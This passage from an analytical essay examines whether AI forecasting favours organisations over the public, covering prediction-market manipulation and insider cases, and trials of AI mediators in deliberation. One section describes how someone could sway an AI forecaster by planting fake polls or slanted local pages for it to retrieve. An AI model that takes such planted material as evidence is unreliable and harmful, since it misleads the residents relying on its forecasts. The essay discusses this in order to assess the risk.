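More than half of the distortion remained after two months. Prices recovered faster in markets with many traders, where 33% of the gap closed in the first week, compared with 17% in markets with few. They also seemed to recover faster when Metaculus had a forecast on the same question (47% against 23%), though this difference could be due to chance. A likely reason is that traders with a second estimate don't have to treat the price as evidence. In the researchers' simulations, a price never recovered if traders took all their beliefs from it.

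AI traders could make manipulation easier or harder. A bot that mostly repeats the market price, as GPT-4.5 did on ForecastBench, would help keep a false price in place, while a bot that does its own research would bet against it and push it back.

The experiment was also very cheap. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move, and a manipulator can expect to lose much less than the amount spent. Under the markets' pricing formula, moving the price from 50% to 55% in a market with 1,000 "yes" and 1,000 "no" contracts in reserve takes about 106 units of Manifold's currency, or roughly a dollar. The manipulator pays an average of 52.5% of face value for contracts worth 50%, and so expects to lose only about 5 cents. In a follow-up on 110 markets that used a currency convertible to dollars, moving a price by 4 points cost $15.72 on average, and the price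 again recovered only partly in the following days.

The economist Colin Camerer found the opposite in an earlier field study, reported in 1998. He placed large bets on random horses at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Racing bettors probably agree more about what each horse's odds should be, and a race settles the question almost at once. Economists have also studied manipulation in laboratories, but usually with only a few markets, where students bet on abstract questions such as how many balls are in an urn.

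Manifold's markets had an average of only 27 traders when the experiment began. Moving the price in a presidential election market would cost far more, and many people would be ready to bet against the manipulator. But a market on whether a town will approve a riverfront tower would probably have few traders, like Manifold's, and the developer could shift its price for a few dollars.

### Moving the event

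A bettor can also change the event itself, as when athletes throw a game. Changing who wins an election is very expensive, but a speaker can add a word to a speech for free. In September 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator of these markets, warned exchanges about bets on whether a person will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event. Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that exchanges must address the higher risk of manipulation before they offer such bets. John Pederson lost his $41,000 on a bet of this kind.

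In the best-documented case of someone betting on an event they could influence, a candidate for governor of California made two bets on his own race on Kalshi and posted about them on social media. According to Katten's *Know The Outcome?* (2026), Kalshi took back $246.36, fined him $2,000 and suspended him for five years. Like every candidate, he had some power over the result, but there is no sign that he changed it. In another case, the CFTC took action over bets on something much easier to change than an election, a former public official's own attendance at the 2026 State of the Union address.

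### Trading on secrets

Insider trading is different, because the trader knows the outcome without changing it. On 23 April 2026, the CFTC brought its first insider trading case over a prediction market, against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US Army sergeant. Mondaq's *Classified Intel, Crypto And A Special Forces Sergeant* (2026) reports the allegations that Van Dyke helped to plan the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, made 13 bets on related events through an overseas market days before it began, and later collected a profit of about $409,881. He also faces criminal charges.

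If the allegations are true, these bets would have made the published forecast more accurate by pushing prices towards what was about to happen. The profit came from people who didn't know about the raid, much as the informed trader's gains did in Hirshleifer's corn market. A sudden price rise could also have warned Maduro.

By October 2026 the CFTC had brought four insider-trading actions. National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that the regulator must show that a trader broke a duty to the source of the information. Betting on your own plans is therefore not insider trading in itself. Some defendants argue that American law doesn't reach trades on foreign markets, or doesn't cover certain contracts at all. Stephanie's *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (2026) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which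 regulates shares, is also watching bets on company earnings.

Some exchanges ban a wider range of conduct than the government may be able to prosecute, according to The Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026). Kalshi caught a video editor betting on the contents of a YouTube channel's unreleased videos after noticing his almost perfect record on long shots. It took back his $5,397.58 profit, fined him $15,000 and suspended him for two years. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, says that transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*, 2026). That claim also serves his business, and it is more convincing for Kalshi than for an overseas market that traders can join under a false location.

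The soldier and the editor seem to have wanted to make money, not to change what the public believed, and neither needed an AI forecast. Their cases show that people will exploit prediction markets, but are weak evidence that organisations with AI do so at the public's expense.

### Influencing the ruling

A prediction market pays out according to an official ruling, called the resolution, which may depend on a news report. On 10 March 2026 an Iranian missile hit open ground near Jerusalem, and Emanuel Fabian of The Times of Israel reported it. Polymarket users had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. According to Slashdot's *Polymarket Gamblers Threaten To Kill Journalist Over Iran Missile Story*, the market's rules didn't count missiles that Israel had intercepted. People who had bet "no" therefore wanted Fabian to write that only a fragment of an interceptor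 had landed.

In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill*, Fabian (2026) describes how bettors then sent him requests, followed by fabricated messages, offers of bribes and death threats. One message, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), gave him 90 minutes to "update the lie". NDTV says Fabian briefly considered revising the report but stood by it. Police opened an investigation and Polymarket banned accounts, according to Ground News' *Polymarket Bans Accounts After Threats Against Israeli Journalist*.

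A bettor who threatens a reporter loses almost nothing unless the police find them. Someone with 100,000 "no" contracts would collect $100,000 if the ruling changed, so even a 1% chance of success is worth $1,000. Even if the threat fails, the reporter may leave out a detail next time, and readers who have never placed a bet would know less about the war.

Such threats are rare, as Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten. He thinks the bigger problem is people exploiting rules that don't match the ordinary meaning of the question. Suppose a market asks whether a council will "approve" a tower by June, and the council approves it subject to a traffic study. Traders who have read the rules will bet on whether that counts as approval, and the price will stop being a useful forecast of whether anyone builds the tower. Exploiting the wording this way is usually legal and requires only reading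 the rules.

AI forecasts have an advantage here because the system isn't betting against the person asking. A resident can ask it to answer the question they meant, even if nobody could write a rule without loopholes for settling it. But a trader can use the same AI to search hundreds of markets for badly worded rules.

### Planting material for AI forecasters

Someone could manipulate an AI forecast by publishing a fake poll or a misleading local news story for the system to find, even though the forecast has no price to push. People can try something similar in discussions that an AI summarises, by tailoring their own comments. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes adversarial attacks, in which someone changes a model's input as little as possible to get a different result, as a form of performative prediction.

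There is no well-documented case of anyone gaming an AI forecaster. The closest case is an accident on the night of the 2018 American midterms, when FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives because of an error in how it handled partial vote counts. Westwood and colleagues describe how the price of a Republican win on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds rose by 2–4 hundredths of a percentage point. The mistaken forecast seems to have misled traders in both markets.

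Publishing a web page costs almost nothing, so the difficulty of misleading a forecasting system depends mostly on what else it retrieves. FutureSearch's forecast about colds cited 212 sources, and one fake page among them would probably make little difference. A search about a town's riverfront might find only a dozen pages, several written by the developer's publicists. Those pages could tilt the forecast without containing anything false. Averaging several runs wouldn't help much if every run used the same pages. Cassi's system discards old or irrelevant material, but it would probably keep a planted page, which would be new and on topic.

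A fake poll planted online can mislead a hedge fund's AI as well as one that makes public forecasts. But the fund doesn't reveal what it is asking or which sources it trusts, so a manipulator has to guess what to plant, and losing money on a trade gives the fund a reason to find out what went wrong. When a public forecast lists its sources, manipulators can see which ones to target, but local residents can also point out that a cited poll of their town never took place.

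## Whether publics lack forecasts or lack agreement

Protecting a town's forecasts from tampering won't help much if forecasts aren't the town's main problem. To see how much of the difficulty comes from not knowing what will happen, we can imagine a free oracle that everybody trusts and that correctly answers every factual question about a policy. This includes conditional questions, such as what rents would be in ten years with and without a riverfront tower. The oracle can't answer questions about what the town ought to want.

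If councillors all want lower rents and disagree only about whether the tower would lower them, an accurate forecast would quickly settle the argument. But residents who learn that the tower will cut rents by 3% and put the old boatyard in shade every afternoon may still disagree about whether the lower rents are worth the shade, because they value different things. They may agree that the town needs homes but disagree about who has to live next to them. Every neighbourhood might be willing to accept a tower if all the others did, but each might wait for the others to go first. The council could also get perfect answers about traffic, rents and shade but never learn that the riverbank is sinking, because it didn't think to ask.

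Someone with a better list of questions could fill the gap in knowledge left by an unasked question. But conflicts over values, who pays and who goes first are not gaps in knowledge. A perfect forecaster could even make them worse, as the reliable flood forecast did for the two farmers who would otherwise have shared their crops.

### Climate, pandemics and housing

Perfect forecasts would settle much of the argument about climate change, including how much warming to expect, what it would destroy and what each way of cutting emissions would cost. But voters would still have to decide how much to give up for people not yet born, and countries that grew rich on coal would still argue with poorer ones about who should pay.

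Whether an oracle could get countries to act together depends on how the damage happens. Suppose ten countries can each cut emissions at a cost of $1 billion, and each cut saves every country $250 million. A cut is worth $2.5 billion in total but only $250 million to the country that pays for it. So no country cuts, however good its forecast of the damage.

Now suppose that the damage comes all at once and costs each country $5 billion unless enough of them cut. If the number of cuts needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20, each extra cut lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. That again saves each country $250 million on average, so again no country cuts. But if the oracle announces that exactly ten cuts are needed, any country that trusts the other nine to cut can pay $1 billion to save itself $5 billion. In this case a forecast solves a problem of cooperation by making every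 contribution decisive. (If the answer were six, the countries would have to argue about which four could stay out.)

In 2010 Britain gave its public a modest tool of this kind, the 2050 Calculator. Anyone could use this open model to choose a mix of wind farms, insulation and other measures and see how it would affect the country's emissions. Civil Service World's *The decline of DECC's 2050 Calculator* doubts that it still plays any role in domestic policy, and attributes its decline to a lack of imagination in the civil service rather than the quality of the model.

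Ignorance is a larger part of the problem in preparing for pandemics. A government that knew a new virus would arrive in March 2031 would buy masks in 2030. Forecasts during a pandemic can also be too vague for hospitals to plan staffing around. Before England lifted its Covid restrictions in July 2021, official advisers projected that daily hospital admissions could be anywhere from 100 to 10,000, according to UnHerd (2024), reporting on a study critical of the projections.

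But Britain's longer-running failure was partly a failure to ask the right questions. Its planners had ranked an influenza pandemic among the gravest national risks for years, and they prepared mainly for influenza. An oracle asked only about influenza would not have produced a forecast about a coronavirus. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, reportedly said that some of the most useful material he received during the pandemic explained how the situation worked rather than forecasting what would happen. Officials could use those explanations to think of options they hadn't considered.

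The main obstacle to new local housing is often who bears the losses. Suppose a tower would save each of a city's 100,000 renters $50 a year, or $5 million in total. Its noise and the lost light would do each of 200 neighbours $5,000 of harm a year, or $1 million in total. Each neighbour has a hundred times as much at stake as each renter, so the neighbours go to the planning meeting and the renters stay at home. If everyone had an accurate forecast of these figures, the neighbours would have even more reason to go. The tower's future residents may not live in the city yet, in which case they can't vote there. Predictions matter too, since many residents doubt that new homes lower rents at all, but correcting that belief would not compensate the neighbours.

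Better forecasts would therefore probably help most with pandemics and least with housing. Three familiar cases can't show what share of public disputes perfect forecasts would end, and nobody seems to have measured it.

### Better predictions or more help

Researchers have measured the value of prediction more exactly for a narrower problem. Suppose a public body has already agreed whom it wants to help. Should it spend its next dollar on choosing those people better, or on helping more of them? Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two with the prediction-access ratio:

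ratio = (gain from slightly expanding access) / (gain from slightly improving prediction)

The money should go to expanding access if the ratio is greater than the cost of expanding access divided by the cost of improving prediction. When the two cost the same, this means any ratio above 1.

In Perdomo's simplest model, a programme has places for a share *α* of the population and gives them to the people it expects to benefit most. The benefits follow a bell curve, and *r* is the correlation between predicted and actual benefit. The ratio is about *r*/*α*. Suppose a tutoring scheme has places for 2% of pupils, and its predictions explain only 1% of the variation in how much pupils would benefit, so *r* is 0.1. The ratio is 0.1/0.02 = 5, so the scheme should add places unless that costs more than five times as much as better prediction. Better predictions only improve the choice of who gets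 the few existing places, whereas each new place helps one more pupil. If the benefit is all or nothing, such as getting a job or not, the ratio is nearly always higher.

The result depends on most people benefiting from the help. It doesn't cover cases like invasive medical tests, where a good prediction also spares people harm. The planner also has to know the costs and be able to estimate what the help achieves.

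Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, apply the ratio to a different goal. Suppose an employment office wants to find the 20% of jobseekers who will be out of work longest, and has enough staff to interview 20% of all jobseekers. They measure its success by the share of that worst-off group who get an interview. If the office's predictions explain 25% of the variation in how long people stay unemployed, their model gives these results:

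| Change | Extra share of the worst-off group found |
|---|---|
| Interview another 1% of jobseekers | 1.6 percentage points |
| Explain another 1% of the variation | 0.6 percentage points |

The ratio is about 2.7, so the office should hire more interviewers unless that costs more than 2.7 times as much as the better predictions.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues conclude from their main theorem that prediction is "a first and last-mile effort". The theorem shows that small improvements in prediction have the greatest effect when predictions explain almost none of the variation. They also have a great effect when predictions explain almost all of it and the office has just enough interviews for everyone it is looking for. When predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variation, a small increase in interviews does at least as much good as an equal improvement in prediction, provided that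 the office has no more interviews than people to find.

They then tested this on the records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained a model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011, and used it to predict how long those who became unemployed in 2015 would be out of work. It explained 15% of the variation, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. About 15% of cases became long-term unemployment, which in Germany means more than a year out of work.

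| Share of jobseekers interviewed | Long-term unemployed found using the model | Found by interviewing at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 10% |
| 25% | 56% | 25% |
| About 40% | 75% | About 40% |

The model did much better than chance, but an office that wanted to reach three quarters of the long-term unemployed would still have to interview about 40% of jobseekers. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues simulated a more accurate model by shrinking all the original model's errors by the same proportion. At most offices' limited capacity, extra interviews did more good than a comparable gain in accuracy. Using a much simpler model, which would fit on a sheet of paper, reduced the share of high-risk jobseekers found by only 1–8%.

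Some programmes may not need to predict individual outcomes. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) describes research in Wisconsin suggesting that early warning systems in schools could deliver much of their value without estimating each pupil's risk. In a simple model of aid that *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) builds on, choosing individuals works better than choosing whole groups, such as schools or districts, only if the groups are fairly equal and the budget is large.

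Cheap AI changes the costs in these calculations. If better predictions were free, an office should take them whatever the ratio. But Perdomo points out that the usual way to improve predictions about people is to collect more information about them, for example through surveys or medical tests, not to buy more computing power. An office with a better language model would still need to find out that a jobseeker has hurt their back.

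These results come from public programmes and are much weaker evidence about public debate. The employment office has a fixed, measurable goal, so it belongs near the optimising end of the scale, and even there accuracy is often not the main constraint. In a debate, people disagree about the assumptions behind the calculation, such as whether taxpayers are willing to pay for the extra interviews and whether the long-term unemployed should come before school-leavers.

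### Accurate forecasts that officials didn't use

Officials have had access to good forecasts for years. In 2010 American intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network, where 4,300 people made about 190,000 forecasts. Researchers later found these forecasts more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports. From 2010 to 2015 the agencies also paid for a forecasting tournament, which a team led by Mellers and the psychologist Philip Tetlock won with even better forecasts.

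Hardly anyone used either. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the projects. One estimated that finished intelligence reports had cited the market 10 to 20 times in all before its funding ran out in 2020. None knew of any attempt to use the tournament's forecasts in a finished report. Samotin and colleagues sorted the interviewees' explanations under five headings:

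| Obstacle | Share of interviewees who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% |
| Decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities | 56% |
| Not knowing how accurate the forecasts were | 48% |
| Difficulty of use | 8% |
| Lack of transparency | 8% |

An oracle that everybody trusted would remove doubts about accuracy but wouldn't give analysts any reason to cite it. Analysts gained nothing professionally from using the market, and it gave a junior colleague's opinion as much weight as their own. One interviewee suspected that middle managers feared a record of their mistakes. No office was responsible for getting the forecasts into reports. The National Intelligence Council took over the market, then returned it to the agency that had developed it, whose leaders decided that running a finished system wasn't their job.

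Some of the lack of interest was reasonable. One interviewee said that most major foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of an event is 20% or 40%. Another thought that the tools had made analysis more accurate but not more useful. But many believed that one senior official who kept asking for the forecasts could have changed everyone else's behaviour, which suggests that the lack of interest would not have been very hard to overcome.

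The interviewees were not a random sample, and Samotin and colleagues counted an explanation under a heading if any of them thought it belonged there. Still, the difference between 48% and 8% is too large for this to explain easily. According to Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar*, Tetlock similarly suggests that American agencies dropped their tournaments because the results showed how inaccurate experienced professionals were. At a conference in June 2026, he said that high-status forecasters have little reason to give numbers because they can at best tie and may lose status if they are wrong (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

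In Britain, Downing Street likewise set up its own forecasting operation and later disbanded it. A former Treasury adviser who now runs forecasting workshops for officials says that ministers' staff often send back documents containing a bare percentage because they are too technical. People who build AI forecasting tools, some of them inside government, have told the adviser that users often don't know which issues to focus on and would rather have help finding the right questions than a probability. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told the June conference that researchers should start with questions policymakers care about, not with the academic literature.

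Governments sometimes avoid a forecast because it is relevant to their plans. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without publishing forecasts from the official budget watchdog. The cost of government borrowing jumped, and Truss resigned within weeks. A more accurate forecast might not have helped, because ministers could have declined to publish it too.

Even some forecasters doubt that all this work has improved decisions. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, by a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, estimates that donors in the effective altruism movement have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with no clear results. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that much of its influence is confidential, including its effect on AI companies' safety policies. The institute can point to one public example, a grant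 programme for better AI tests that its forecasts partly inspired. Outsiders cannot check the confidential cases, and the institute's head conceded that the impact has so far been well short of what they had hoped.

### Disputes about values that turn on facts

Forecasts could still do more for publics than this record suggests, because people who seem to disagree about values may actually disagree about what will happen. A resident who says that the tower would ruin the town may mean that it would cause traffic jams. One way to find out is to ask whether any forecast would change their mind. A traffic forecast is relevant if they would support the tower as long as traffic rose by less than 5%, but not if they would oppose it whatever the traffic.

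Vague language can also hide disagreements that people need to discuss. Tetlock points out that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. Two councillors can both call flooding a distinct possibility, vote for the same cheap flood wall, and learn only when it floods that they had very different risks in mind. Asking each of them for a number would have revealed the disagreement, even if neither number was very accurate.

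There is a little evidence on how often opponents can reach agreement. *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* looks back at a project from 2019 in which pairs of people with opposite views wrote a joint summary of the evidence. Four of the eight pairs reached a shared conclusion:

| Agreed | Did not agree |
|---|---|
| Whether eating less slows ageing | Whether settling space would make human extinction less likely |
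| The benefits and harms of eating meat | The benefits and harms of gene editing |
| The benefits and harms of circumcision | The benefits and harms of abortion |
| The economic effects of automation | Whether spiritual experiences are scientifically valid |

The pairs that failed were not consistently the ones disputing values. Whether settling space would make extinction less likely is a factual question, while eating meat raises many moral ones. All eight pairs were volunteers willing to work with an opponent, so their success rate of one half is probably higher than a town meeting's would be.

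Discussion barely narrows some factual disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute once had superforecasters who doubted that AI could cause human extinction spend dozens of hours discussing it with people who were worried. The doubters' average estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. An infallible forecaster could have settled the question, but discussion didn't. A public can therefore stay divided over a question of fact for as long as over a question of values.

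People may also choose their predictions to fit what they already want. A resident who dislikes the look of the tower will find the traffic forecast easy to believe, and if it turns out to be wrong, may worry about the drains instead. Even enthusiasts for AI forecasting can resist it. Scott Alexander used two systems to forecast whether the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. The forecasts were 1% and 2.2%. In Astral Codex Ten, he writes that his movement had put its money and energy into such a treaty, and that he didn't give up on it because he thought the question was unlike those the systems are good at. He may be right, given how badly forecasters have done on AI, but he admits that he was rejecting the systems' forecasts the first time they seriously challenged his worldview.

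### Forecasts and bargains

A forecast may help neighbours and a developer agree on compensation for a new tower, even though it can't make the neighbours like the tower. In a hypothetical case, the tower is worth $600,000 to the developer, and heavy traffic would cost the neighbours $2 million in total. The neighbours think heavy traffic has a 50% chance, so they want at least $1 million. The developer thinks the chance is 10% and offers $200,000. They can't agree, because the developer won't pay more than $600,000. If both sides came to trust a forecast of 20%, the neighbours would expect to lose $400,000, and any payment between $400,000 and $600,000 would leave both better off.

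The developer and the neighbours could also make a deal without agreeing on a forecast. The developer could promise to pay $2 million if the traffic is heavy. By its own estimate, that would cost only $200,000 on average, and the neighbours would be fully covered. But they would have to trust the developer to stay in business and keep its promise. A conditional forecast could help here too, by estimating how likely the developer is to pay if the traffic is heavy. If the answer is 40%, the neighbours could insist that a bank hold the money in advance, then ask for a new forecast. Countries negotiating over emissions have much the same problem trusting each other's promises.

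The forecast has to estimate what the tower would cause. Councils are more likely to approve towers where demand for housing is already rising, so rents may go up faster in towns that approve them, even if each tower keeps rents lower than they would otherwise have been. A forecaster who looked only at what usually happens after approval would then get the effect backwards. Astral Codex Ten makes this point about election candidates. A party might nominate a radical only during an economic crisis, when voters would have turned against the government anyway. The radical would then have a high chance of winning if nominated, even if a moderate would always have done better in the same conditions. FutureSearch added an option for causal forecasts after reading a draft of the essay, although nobody can check such forecasts directly.

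### What low prices change

AI has removed most of the cost and delay of getting a forecast, but the American experience suggests that these were not the main obstacles inside government. The intelligence agencies already had a working classified prediction market, and only 8% of the interviewees mentioned difficulty of use. Price matters more to people outside government, such as residents' associations, who never had such a market.

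Low prices might also help people find the right questions. For $400, a council could ask 50 questions about a riverfront plan at $8 each and look into any surprising answers. If one question was about the ground under the tower, the council might learn that the riverbank was sinking. People would still have to decide which surprises mattered, and AI has not been very good at writing questions on complex topics.

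AI systems also explain their forecasts, which the intelligence agencies' projects did not do in any organised way. One interviewee told Samotin and colleagues that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it. Alexander thinks people may accept a precise number more readily from a machine than from a person, because science fiction has taught them to expect it. But a reader of *The Rationale-Shaped Hole At The Heart Of Forecasting* warned that sceptics who used to say that forecasters made up their numbers might now say that an AI made up the reasons.

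### Firms that ignored their own forecasts

If office politics and badly chosen questions keep publics from gaining much from forecasts, they might do the same to firms. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries and noted that businesses, like policymakers, had been slow to use prediction markets in decisions. More recently, Wei Li, chief investment strategist at the asset manager BlackRock, called single-number forecasts basically pointless over strategic horizons, and BlackRock uses scenarios instead.

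Google has tried prediction markets twice. Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes one of them, Prophit, which opened to employees in 2005. About a fifth of them placed bets over the next three years, on questions such as how many people would use Gmail by the end of the quarter. The forecasts were accurate, though slightly too optimistic about Google, and at least one changed a decision. When the forecast was a very low chance that Google would fill a senior post on time, executives who had missed that goal for six quarters made some hard choices and filled it. The team had built Prophit mainly as a product for the public, but American gambling law blocked that launch, and the market closed in 2011.

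Schwarz, who now runs FutureSearch, started a second prediction market at Google in 2020. It attracted 15,000 employees, but few managers would pay for it. He offered its forecasts to the teams that decided how many computers and how much power to buy for data centres, where a mistake could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the managers accepted that the market would make their forecasts more accurate. They still didn't want it, because their incentives were to make the process transparent and easy to adjust, and because the existing process also settled which parts of Google got scarce computers. Even in a company with a clear measure of profit, forecasting was partly a way for people who wanted different things to negotiate.

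Other parts of Schwarz's account closely match the government cases. At Waymo, the self-driving car company that shares a parent with Google, a vice-president agreed that Schwarz's safety forecasts would help divisions share information, but said his division was trying to restrict that sharing. In 2022 Google's market ran a contest in which employees forecast when Google would add language models to Gmail and how large its next model would be. Six months in, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Schwarz realised that executives would have wanted forecasts about Microsoft and OpenAI instead.

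The premise that optimisers find forecasts easier to use is therefore too simple for large companies. Their managers protect their positions much as intelligence analysts do, and sometimes ask the wrong questions. Google's managers turned forecasts down before AI could match the best human forecasters, but they did so for reasons other than inaccuracy. A firm that ignores good forecasts may eventually lose out to competitors, though Google remained one of the most profitable companies in the world while ignoring its own.

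A trading program avoids most of these difficulties because nobody has to persuade a manager before each trade. Its owner chose the question and the goal in advance, and the program buys when a forecast crosses a set threshold. A town could run its flood gates the same way once residents had agreed how high the river may rise before the gates close. It couldn't decide about the riverfront tower this way, because residents have not agreed what they want from the land.

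## What AI does for deliberation itself

A town that hasn't agreed what it wants from its riverfront needs help deliberating as well as forecasting. AI can summarise what hundreds of residents think, keep a meeting in order, ask people questions that make them examine their views, or draft a statement that most of them could accept. The case that AI forecasting favours optimisers holds only if such help doesn't make up for what a property developer gains from forecasts. Trials since 2024 give some idea of how much AI helps deliberation.

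### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

The best-known system of this kind comes from Google DeepMind. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it mostly on groups of about five people, who never spoke to each other. Each question took about 15 minutes:

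1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model uses these opinions to write many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. The program treats the predicted rankings as votes, holds a simulated election and shows the group the leading statements.
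5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and each privately writes a criticism of the winner.
6. The first model writes new candidates that take the criticisms into account, and the program and the participants choose again.

The first model was trained on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on those participants' rankings. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives 32 as a typical number of candidate statements and credits the simulated election with most of the system's success at writing statements that people endorse.

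The way the program counts votes matters. Suppose seven residents are considering three statements about a riverfront tower:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 supporters | Full tower | Half-height tower | No tower |
| 2 waverers | Half-height tower | Full tower | No tower |
| 2 opponents | No tower | Half-height tower | Full tower |

If only first choices counted, the full tower would win with three votes. The Habermas Machine can use the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. The half-height tower then wins, because it beats the full tower by 4 to 3 and the option of no tower by 5 to 2. The method also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when a model has written dozens of them.

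### What the first experiments found

The 2024 experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators received some training and a bonus for every statement that their group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers allowed for length. The human mediators were not professionals and could not revise their statements after criticism.

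The machine also left groups less divided. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the difference between the percentage of members on each side of a question, so a group of five that splits 4–1 scores 80 − 20 = 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. When one person in a group split 3–2 joins the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so the average rise equals one such switch in every five groups. Agreement did not change in a comparison group of 372 people, who read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator.

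This may be a benefit of mediation in general. The researchers found a similar movement towards agreement in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. If so, the AI's main contribution would be to make mediation quick enough for a town to use routinely, since it wrote its statements in seconds while people took several minutes.

Majorities grew somewhat more often than minorities did, but the machine's statements still reflected minority views. On average, minorities made up 29% of a group, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statement, by the researchers' measure of its wording. That weight rose to 36% after the criticisms.

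Tessler and colleagues then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Over three weekly sessions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. These experiments measured agreement and how people rated the statements, but not whether anyone became better informed. The assembly heard no expert testimony and the machine does not check facts, so a group could agree on a false statement.

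### AI in a live discussion

Other systems take part in live discussions. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of the public receives balanced briefing material, discusses an issue in small groups and answers the same questions before and after. In 2021, 962 Americans did this by video about climate and energy, using an automated moderator developed at Stanford University. The moderator gave each speaker 45 seconds, prompted people who had been quiet and asked the group to vote on when to move on. A separate sample of 661 people only answered the questions.

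Participants' answers changed significantly, compared with the second sample, on 22 of the 27 questions that most sharply divided the parties. Republican support for many climate proposals rose from around 35% to 55% or more. Participants also learned more about the climate. A year later, how much they cared about climate change was more closely tied to which party they wanted to control Congress than it was for people who had not taken part.

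Face-to-face Deliberative Polls had similarly narrowed party divisions. Tessler and colleagues cite a study in which participants rated the automated version about as highly as discussions with human moderators. But the organisers did not randomly assign people to human or automated moderators. Participants also received briefings and heard from expert panels, while the second sample did neither. So the results suggest that the whole event still works when software runs the meetings, but they do not suggest that the software itself changed anyone's mind.

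Some newer trials do isolate the AI's effect. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided real money between charities after five-minute text discussions. In the larger of two studies, with 675 people, each group had one round without AI and two with different styles of AI facilitator. The AI did not significantly increase agreement, but it shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points.

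People still preferred the rounds with AI, mainly because they found them more inclusive, although neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed that participation had become more equal. Participants also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the AI was influencing where the money went. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes this as a recurring pattern in which facilitation rarely improves consensus but remains popular.

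This is a tougher test than the 2024 experiments in one way, because the decisions had consequences. But the groups knew that agreeing would give their choices more weight in the final payout, so they already had a reason to converge. The facilitators were ordinary chatbots with written instructions, whereas the Habermas Machine was trained on thousands of people's rankings.

AI did better when the group had a right answer to find. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person knew some facts that the other two did not, and each person's facts pointed to a different candidate. The group could identify the best one only by pooling their facts. A language model that did not know which candidate was best summarised the chat, prompted quiet members and argued for alternatives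 when people agreed too quickly.

| Condition | Groups in which all three chose correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI | 15 of 46 (32.6%) |
| AI messages each person privately | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |
| AI messages the whole group | 26 of 46 (56.5%) |

Part of this gain may have come from greater agreement rather than better information. A group counted as correct only if it was unanimous, and groups with AI were much more likely to be unanimous. Groups without AI revealed an average of 1.7 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 2.3 when the AI addressed the whole group. When the AI wrote to people privately, the average was 1.9, which was not a significant increase, yet accuracy rose just as much.

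A town has this kind of problem when one resident knows that the riverbank is sinking but doesn't tell the others. A developer's planning team can have the same problem, and so can any firm when it hires. A tool that helps any group pool its knowledge therefore doesn't obviously help the town catch up with the developer.

### Preparing to disagree, and to lose

AI can also help before a discussion starts. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, had 1,173 Americans read about a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes. They then spent seven minutes talking to a chatbot, writing answers to set questions or watching an unrelated video. The chatbot asked people what they thought, what they knew and how an opponent might reason. It had instructions not to push them towards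 any view. Afterwards, the participants discussed the policy in groups of three.

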